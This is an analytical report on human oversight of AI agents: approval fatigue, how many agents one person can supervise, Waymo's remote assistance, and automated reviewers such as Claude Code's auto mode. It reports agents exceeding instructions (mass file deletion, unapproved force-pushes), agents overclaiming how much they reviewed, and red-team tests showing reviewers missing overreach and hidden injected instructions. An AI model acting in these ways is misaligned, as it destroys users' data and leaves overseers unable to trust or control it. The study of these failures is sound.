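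People may also pay little attention to what an agent does between approvals. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits for the agent, planned the work with it and reviewed the code afterwards. They rarely followed the agent while it worked, and when they did, they only skimmed its log. One likely reason is that they had broken the work into small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check.

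Some interviewees also took shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was right. Anyone who relied on the tests would have missed the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Interviews are good for uncovering this kind of reasoning, but a sample of 17 people is too small to show how common it is. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, when agents typically worked for shorter stretches.

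Surveys reach more people but rely on self-reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of those asked about permission requests, 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent admitted to skimming them, and 21 percent admitted to approving them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

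*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found little evidence that those who review an agent's code carefully are more careful about approving its actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code does not make up for approving actions without close review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

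Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure somebody, also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. Training that only warns guardians about incidents would probably achieve little.

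### Reports of damaged and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of damage in 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the cases involved some permanent loss.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. A few involved both. Such reports can show how approval goes wrong but not how often, because people rarely post complaints about requests they correctly refused.

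The 80 cases suggest that approval requests do much of their harm indirectly, by annoying people until they turn them off. This makes c zero for any action that would have triggered a request. One user disabled an agent's protection against deleting files so that it could remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for computer commands.

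In the other 31 cases, more attention might not have helped. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's changes in a temporary area so that the user can see which files changed and discard the changes, though this would not help if the agent had leaked a password.

### Which requests people do examine

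Developers say they check requests most carefully when those requests could do the most damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 64 percent do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all are more willing to let an agent read than make changes. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues were least likely to approve requests to read passwords and other sensitive files with little scrutiny, though 21 percent often did so. For requests to access the internet and connected tools, 36 percent often did so.

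These good intentions are hard to reconcile with the fact that 910 of 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The most likely explanation is that people scrutinise a request only after something makes it stand out. A dangerous command shown in the same box and typeface as the previous fifty does not stand out, however serious its effect. By contrast, Yan's participants could see at once that a message would be public or that a purchase would cost $25.

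Wu and colleagues' survey offers some support for this. Developers who inspected "diffs", which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. They may simply be more careful people, but developers who reviewed most of the code carefully were generally no better, so having something concrete to look at may matter more than diligence.

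People therefore seem most likely to examine an unusual request whose effect is described in terms of something they already care about, such as money, privacy or their reputation. They are much less likely to examine a technical command, a familiar request or an action that looks like a helpful extra. The clinic manager has a fair chance of stopping a $20,000 payment if she can see in the request that the account is new and she gets only a few such requests a month, but a poor chance if it reads "execute payment batch 51" and arrives after fifty others. Even in Yan's favourable conditions, people approved about 40 percent of the actions they should have refused, so the manager's approval should not be the only safeguard for a payment that nobody can recover.

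## How many agents can one person oversee at once?

Suppose the clinic joins a group of twenty clinics, and its manager becomes the guardian of twenty purchasing agents, one for each clinic. Her workload depends on what she has to do. Following all twenty agents as they work is very demanding, answering questions they send her is much easier, and setting common rules may be easier still. Published figures for how many machines one person can handle range from about two to a hundred, largely because they describe different jobs.

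### Watching continuously

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell when the number rose by eight or more, and improved when it dropped by as much.

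Spotting a missing dot is very different from supervising an agent, and software could raise the alarm more reliably than a person, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. But sudden jumps in the number of agents are a realistic problem for a guardian, because one of her agents could start eight sub-agents without asking her.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person trying to read every line as it appeared would fall behind a single agent.

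### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required level of performance. They often estimate it from two measurements, neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone, on average, before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and tell it.

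**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

If a robot can work alone for 18 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the operator can help nine others before it needs her again, so she can oversee ten in all. A later version of the formula adds waiting time to interaction time, because a robot may stand idle while the operator is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each robot waits four minutes on average, the fan-out drops from ten to four.

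*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested such formulas on identical remote robots with independent tasks. Twelve people each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something on a robot's camera. The score was the number of objects fetched minus the number of robots still in the maze when time ran out.

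Operators collected more objects as their teams grew to six robots, but larger teams brought no further gain. They lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four, and did best with four to six. With larger teams, they got worse at choosing which robot to help next.

None of the four prediction methods Crandall and Cummings tried was consistently accurate. The basic formula's estimate rose almost in proportion to the size of the team used for the measurements. People with only two robots fussed over them and changed their routes, so neglect time looked short, whereas people with eight left them alone for longer. The version that included waiting times gave steadier estimates, but they were too low. A company therefore can't time a guardian with two agents and calculate from that how she would manage twenty.

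### Twenty agents with questions

The formula is still useful for rough planning. If each of the manager's twenty agents asks three questions an hour, and each answer takes her two minutes, she would need 120 minutes of attention per hour, which is two people's work without a break. If software or a colleague settles nine out of ten questions, she needs 12 minutes.

If an agent asks a question every 20 minutes and each one takes two minutes of a person's time, its fan-out is ten. But ten agents would already be too many for one person, because questions don't arrive evenly spaced. The table assumes that questions arrive at random and agents carry on with other work while they wait.

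| Agents | Answering time per hour | Average wait before she starts on a question | Last answer if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 48 minutes | 4 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 60 minutes | Keeps growing | 20 minutes |
| 20 | 120 minutes | Keeps growing | 40 minutes |
| 20, with one question in ten reaching her | 12 minutes | 15 seconds | 40 minutes |

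Adding a ninth agent more than doubles the average wait. A guardian who is busy for 54 minutes of every hour has almost no time to catch up when several questions arrive close together, and no time for anything else.

Filtering solves the everyday problem but may not help when the agents share a fault. Suppose the group's main supplier changes its ordering website, and all twenty agents ask what to do at the same moment. If the filter classes the problem as serious and passes every question on, the last clinic waits 40 minutes. Because her everyday load is light, the group may also be tempted to give her more agents. With eighty, she would spend 48 minutes an hour on questions that pass the filter, and in a shared fault the last clinic would wait two hours and 40 minutes.

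Software can combine identical questions so that she answers once. That would work for the website, but not if each clinic has a different amount of vaccine left and needs its own decision. The 12-minute figure also assumes the questions that reach her are no harder than those the filter removes. If the filter removes the easy ones and the rest take ten minutes each, twenty agents will again take up her whole hour.

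A cautious group would therefore plan for the longest wait it can accept as well as for the average load. If no clinic can safely wait more than ten minutes, and all the agents might ask different questions at once, the manager should oversee five agents.

The order in which a person answers agents' questions also matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent that lacks a fact can search old records for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. Answering one question delays the others, so the best order depends on the entire queue, and a new task can change which of two earlier questions should come first.

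An agent therefore can't tell from its uncertainty alone whether to interrupt. Wang and colleagues propose coordinating questions centrally and estimating how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the average cost of their method was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. They also recommend letting an agent withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. They assume that every answer is correct and that no agent acts on a guess, so their results cover delay and cost but not mistakes, which guardians worry about most.

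### One commander and a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers yes, based on a US military research exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed ground robots and drones, some real and some simulated, as they searched a mock town for hazards and targets.

The commander mostly gave orders to groups of vehicles. For example, the commander could order an inspection of the outside of a building, and a central program then picked suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries could swap places with fresh ones. The team did much of the thinking before the mission, when it wrote plans and tested them in simulation.

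According to the abstract, the commander's estimated workload "frequently" crossed the overload threshold, but in the introduction only 3.2 percent of 12,181 workload estimates are classed as overload. Both can be true if the crossings were common but short. The study had only two commanders, both trained on the system, so it shows that the job is possible but not that an ordinary employee could do it.

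The commander didn't have to make a separate judgment about each robot, and if a simulated explosive disabled one, another could often take over its job. The twenty purchasing agents could work similarly for some tasks. The manager could order all of them to stop buying a recalled brand of syringe without needing to know which agent cancelled which order. But if one agent pays a fraudster $20,000, correct payments by the other nineteen don't make up for the loss.

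### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant, according to its *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026). Assistants can cover that many cars because they respond to requests instead of watching the cars. A car sends a request when it needs information, and it can reject the assistant's advice.

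Waymo also reports more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride, even if they never pause. The cars must therefore do nearly all the driving unaided. These figures don't show how often the cars request help, because a typical ride might involve one ten-second question or none.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate autonomous vehicles how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora and Tesla also withheld how long signals take to travel between car and assistant. The report is openly critical of the industry, but it is right that outsiders need to know how often staff step in. Without that figure, they can't tell how demanding it is for one assistant to cover 43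 cars.

A fast answer can also be wrong. Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. One incident doesn't establish an error rate, but it is a reason to judge remote assistance by its accuracy as well as by staffing and response times.

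### When all the cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

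SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, gives a much harsher account. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, so the people trying to clear the streets had to wait for help.

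If 1,500 cars had each sent one request at once, and 70 assistants had spent two minutes on each, the last car would have waited more than 40 minutes. The real numbers that night are unknown. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars, although it had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

The queue may not explain every stalled car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, which Waymo's account doesn't mention. Hiring more assistants would shorten the queue but wouldn't help a car that can't connect to them.

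The stalled cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an assistant may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The fan-out formula also assumes independence, but the twenty purchasing agents might compete for a supplier's last boxes of vaccine. The manager would then have to decide between clinics, and she couldn't do that by answering whichever agent asked first.

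Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, since it is sensible for one car to request confirmation at a dark signal, but disastrous when a whole fleet does so. Waymo had adopted the practice early on, when it had fewer cars. It later began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which reduces the queue of requests. Waymo's response also includes a triage system for operational problems, but SFCTA notes that the company wouldn't say when it would have more capacity to respond.

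### How many software agents people run

Most people who use coding agents run few at a time. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of data from Claude Code and found that 84 percent of users never ran more than two agents at once. Another 11.4 percent peaked at three, and 4.7 percent reached four or more. Even users who sometimes ran several spent over 80 percent of their active time running only one.

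The data cover one product and don't count sub-agents, so someone with one session open may have had many agents working. Jellyfish Research suspects that human attention is the limit. That is plausible, but many users may have had only one task to do.

Newer figures for Codex, OpenAI's rival product, are similar. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counts agents as simultaneous if they worked in separate threads and overlapped for at least 30 seconds. In the week before 11 June 2026, 67.4 percent of users with business accounts and 63.9 percent of those with personal accounts never ran two at once.

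By contrast, only 10.7 percent of OpenAI's own staff kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6 percent ran five or more at some point that week. The most intensive 1 percent averaged at least 71 hours of agent work a day, or about three agents running around the clock. Johnston and colleagues stress that these employees have unlimited use of the product and know it unusually well. The study is also OpenAI's analysis of its own product. It shows that some people will run more than two agents at once, but it contains no evidence of how well anyone supervised five.

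Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at their research organisation who regularly run parallel agent sessions, most commonly three at once. Several had found an agent waiting for an answer they didn't know it needed, and one couldn't remember what they had told an agent in another window. The developers were more likely to miss questions and errors than any other signals, even though these were the ones that needed an immediate response.

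The researchers then built a tool that plans which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a summary of each session and shows on one screen which agent needs help. They tested it on 16 other developers, who each worked on two small software projects, one with the tool and one without.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak number of agents | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
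| Developers who finished all six tasks | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Better information let people run about one more agent and work 63 percent faster, but it didn't significantly improve their sense of control or how successful they felt when they redirected an agent. The tasks lasted at most 20 minutes and the developers didn't have to review the code, so the experiment shows that a good display helps people keep several agents busy, but not whether they would also catch the agents' mistakes. In real work, reviewing the code might have used up much of the time saved.

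### Errors that no agent asks about

Findings about physical robots may not apply to software agents, because many robot failures are obvious. A stalled taxi blocks the street and other drivers complain. In the maze experiment, the display warned the operator when a robot had arrived, found an object or was running out of time. When a software agent pays the wrong supplier, the operator sees a completed payment that looks the same as a correct one.

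This undermines the most important input to the fan-out formula, neglect time. Neglect time should end when performance falls below an acceptable level, but if nobody can see the fall, observers will tend to measure how long the agent runs before it stops or asks for help. An overconfident agent that never asks will appear to have a very long neglect time, and the formula will imply that its guardian can oversee more agents like it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code was working autonomously for longer. Better models may well be the reason, but duration alone doesn't show whether an agent needs less supervision or only asks for less.

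An overseer cannot safely rely on agents' own reports alone. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents are honest about how much of a set of files they have read. In one experiment, six models carried out 1,200 reviews, half with sub-agents. Sub-agents increased the share of the material that the models read, but incomplete reviews could still mislead readers about how much they covered. A manager who added agents might therefore get more material checked but still not know which parts had been missed.

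If only one in ten questions from her twenty purchasing agents reaches her, she spends 12 minutes an hour answering them. That leaves 48 minutes to check what the agents do without asking. If each agent takes 30 such actions an hour and she needs a minute to check one, she can check 48 of the 600 actions, or 8 percent. She would do better to concentrate on new bank accounts and large payments than to pick at random, but she can only target the kinds of error she expects.

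### Do agents exceed a human's span of control?

"Span of control" is the number of people one manager can supervise directly. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents call for legal infrastructure to supplement span of control, because courts and other existing processes work too slowly. They would register each agent to an identified person or company. Software would then check the agent's authority for each act, as it happens, against machine-readable legal terms.

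Their concern is justified for anyone expected to follow agents' work in detail, since a person can't read fast enough to keep up with even one coding agent. Nobody could have followed each of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident. But the argument is weaker for a guardian who directs a group or answers occasional questions, because one person can sometimes do that for dozens of machines.

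Terms written in advance could stop a payment above the manager's limit, but not a permitted payment for vaccines that the clinic doesn't need. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their scheme's open questions.

A simpler response is to run fewer agents or appoint more guardians. Companies have a reason to resist, since each extra supervisor reduces their savings, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets no maximum number of agents per person. A company that gives one employee twenty agents should at least know how many questions they ask, how long she takes to answer, what happens when they all ask at once, and how much of their other work anyone checks. If it has never measured these things, it has no basis for claiming that she oversees the agents.

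## Can software do part of the guardian's watching?

A manager with twenty agents can check only a small share of what they do, and she may approve a bad action even when an agent asks her about it. AI companies therefore offer automated reviewers, usually AI models, that read the actions an agent proposes and decide which ones may run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the best documented of these, auto mode in Claude Code, is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, so it already handles most approvals for many users.

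### How auto mode decides

Suppose a programmer asks Claude to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. Claude lists the branches, picks the ones that look old and issues a command to delete them from a shared server. Auto mode handles these actions in up to three steps:

- **Rules.** Listing the branches changes nothing, so it passes without review. So do most edits to files inside the project, which the programmer can usually undo.
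- **A fast check.** The delete command goes to an AI model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
- **A slower check.** If the fast check flags the command, the model looks at it again and reasons before deciding. It should block this one, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

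Claude receives the reason for a refusal and an instruction to find a safer way. The programmer gets a notification but doesn't have to respond. Auto mode pauses and goes back to asking the programmer to approve actions only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

That handover needs a human who is there to answer. In March 2026, an unattended run stopped when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, Claude now keeps working, although the refused action still doesn't run. A guardian who set up a nightly job in March and relied on repeated refusals to end it may not know that the job now continues.

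The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't sway the verdict. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker might have hidden instructions in them. But this means the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

Sub-agents need extra checks because they take instructions from another agent, and a reviewer could mistake those instructions for the user's wishes. Auto mode checks a task when the main agent delegates it, and can refuse it. It also checks the sub-agent's actions as they happen. When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer checks all its work again in case something the sub-agent read misled it, but can then only attach a warning to the sub-agent's report.

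### What the March 2026 error rates can support

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on 25 March 2026. It measured them on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
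| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the fast check had caught. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. This choice is defensible, since annoyed users tend to turn protection off, but a guardian should know that the company made it for her.

The reviewer missed nine of the 52 cases, or 17 percent. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Even if they were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9 and 30 percent. The sample shows that the reviewer misses a substantial minority of such cases, but it is too small to establish whether the reviewer is better than a rival that misses 10 percent.

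The 0.4 percent figure is much more precise, at least for Anthropic's own staff, but it still allows many false alarms. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would stop about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six refusals would be mistaken. These mistakes matter little if the agent finds another way, but they matter more when refusals accumulate and reach a human, who may have learned to regard the reviewer as oversensitive.

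In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treats this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. It may also treat the user's approval of an earlier action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

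Consent is harder to judge than danger because you can usually tell from a command what it will destroy, but the user may have said what they want in only a few hurried words. If the clinic manager told a new human assistant to "sort out the vaccine supplier", the assistant wouldn't know whether that included cancelling the contract, but would probably ask. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask.

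### Later tests and other companies' figures

*Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), by the British AI safety company Apollo Research, describes testing the reviewer by inserting failures and attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo told Anthropic which attacks had succeeded, and Anthropic gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, old and new, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

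The unseen attacks are the better evidence, because Anthropic could not have fitted the reviewer to them. But the result doesn't show that the 17 percent has fallen to 7, because Apollo's attacks were artificial and malicious, while the 52 cases came from agents trying to help. Anthropic warns against applying the 7 percent to real work. The newly missed attacks show that an update can break a check that used to work.

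OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

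OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 percent of artificial cases of overreach, while Anthropic's reviewer caught 83 percent of 52 real cases. Artificial cases may be easier to catch, and with so few real cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer on. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so nearly all of Claude's advantage came from the agent itself, and the test is weak evidence of which company has the better reviewer. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

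Independent tests with vague requests produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that didn't make clear how far it was allowed to go. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all changes never reached the reviewer because they were file edits inside the project. The reviewer also missed 70 percent of the excessive actions it did check. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because the kind of task was different.

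*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three products on the same tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposes to delete somebody else's, and the reviewer approves. Of the actions that went beyond what the answer key permitted, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 (54 percent), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93 percent), and the reviewer in Qwen Code, a Chinese product, approved 28 of 35 (80 percent).

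These figures reflect what the requests left out more than how well the reviewers judged. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Missed, vague request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, vague request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
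|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67 percent miss rate differs from the earlier 54 percent because its reviewer sometimes gave different verdicts on the same action. Over three rounds, the reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

The agents also improved when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, proposing no excessive action in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so the list was complete and correct. A real guardian will forget some limits, but even an incomplete list is likely to be worth the few minutes it takes to write.

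### Objections to automated reviewers

Blycha and colleagues warn that an AI monitor is exposed to the same risks as the agent it monitors. They cite research in which a language model recognised its own output and rated it more favourably than other models' output. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, every reviewer came from the same company as its agent, and Qwen Code used the same model as agent and reviewer.

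A further check adds less when it makes the same errors as the checks before it. If two reviewers each miss 17 percent of dangerous actions and their errors are unrelated, about 3 percent of those actions get past both. If they miss the same actions, 17 percent get past both.

Trębacz and colleagues reply that the reviewer has a different job. An agent trying to finish a task may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Blycha and colleagues suggest that the reviewer also run on a different model. Both measures should help with errors of judgement, but neither supplies information that nobody gave. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions, and even the lowest miss rate was 29 percent when requests were vague. A fixed spending limit is a better second layer than another model because it doesn't depend on a model's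 judgement.

Blycha and colleagues also object that monitoring can identify a problem without preventing it. This is true of software that only raises alerts, and OpenAI's alerts did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. The objection applies less to auto mode, which stops an action before it runs. However, auto mode's final check on a sub-agent can only warn about what has already happened.

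Apollo Research leaves open when a reviewer that can block an agent should step in. Stepping in as soon as the agent writes something risky will stop many drafts that would never have done harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the work leaves fewer chances to prevent damage.

Automated review could also worsen the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe, by giving people even less practice. In OpenAI's example, the agent stopped to ask the user three times in 10,000 actions. At that rate, a clinic agent that takes 500 actions a week would ask the manager a question about once every seven weeks.

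In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, which suggests that people weren't looking closely anyway. This is a strong argument for letting software check routine commands, but it doesn't address the gradual loss of skill. One could also argue that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues point out, however, that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise.

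Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement to human review, for matters that need no judgement. To keep people alert, they suggest rotating overseers, having them regularly do the work without AI, and not assigning oversight to anyone who gains from an approval. An organisation can also plant errors to see whether the overseer finds them. The clinic manager's deputy could slip an invoice with the wrong bank account into her monthly check. Such a test would measure her attention directly, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the results.

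Finally, somebody has to answer for the reviewer. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI gives a similar warning. But Anthropic sets the limits of three and twenty refusals, users can't change them, and Anthropic has altered what happens to unattended runs that reach them. The provider should therefore answer for whether the reviewer works as described and for telling customers when it changes, while the deployer should answer for which tasks it trusts the reviewer with.

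Blycha and colleagues propose a useful restriction on software reviewers that learn from a guardian's past decisions. Such a reviewer could narrow what an agent may do or require further approval, but never widen the agent's authority. If it failed, it might let through something the guardian had neglected to forbid, but it could not override her prohibitions. Their larger scheme is untested, but a company could adopt this rule without the rest.

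### What the guardian still has to do

The guardian has to set the limits, because a reviewer can't apply a rule she hasn't stated. If a user tells Claude to wait for a review before deploying some code, auto mode blocks the deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude thinks the review has taken place. Anthropic warns that the reviewer rereads such limits from the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when the software condenses a long session. Permanent limits should therefore be fixed rules in the settings. OpenAI's documentation also describes how an organisation can customise the policy that its reviewer applies.

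The guardian also still has to judge consent herself. Auto mode requires specific approval, so "you can force-push" doesn't authorize a force-push until the user names the branch, and the approval then normally covers one action. This is tedious but sensible, because misread consent caused most of the misses Anthropic examined.

Consent needs particular care when an action affects other people. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic interviews customers about what they still check themselves. Evan Magnussen of the health company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto checks each step by hand when Claude works on live systems, and says "you're still responsible for what happens". Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may not be typical, but Anthropic also advises checking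 high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

The third task is to deal with what the reviewer passes on. Repeated refusals usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems, according to Anthropic, but they can also mean the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't. In auto mode, approving the pending action restarts automatic review, so a guardian in a hurry can clear the warning without finding out why the actions were refused. Blycha and colleagues propose recording the name of the person who gives each approval and narrowing the agent's authority if too many requests arrive. After an unattended run, somebody should look at what the reviewer refused and what the agent did instead.

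## Is it fair to blame a guardian who could not have stopped the agent?

The manager with twenty purchasing agents can check 48 of the 600 actions they take in an hour. Suppose one of the other 552 is a $20,000 payment to a fraudster. The money leaves in seconds, she receives no question from any agent beforehand, and the register of agents lists her as the person responsible. The law may well make the group of clinics bear the loss, but that doesn't settle whether she deserves to be reprimanded or fired over a payment she never saw.

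### The nearest human takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this worry in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

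Elish's cases are well-known accidents. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had been signalled to close. They then cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Both crews made mistakes, but Elish complains that public accounts dwelt on those mistakes and neglected the designs that had made them likely.

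For agents, the argument runs as follows. A company hands decisions over to software because software is faster and cheaper. It keeps a person on as overseer, although it has every reason to know that people are bad at watching machines. When something goes wrong, the investigation ends with the overseer, who had a duty to stop it and didn't. The overseer takes the blame for a system that saves the company money. Worse, blaming the overseer removes the pressure to repair the system.

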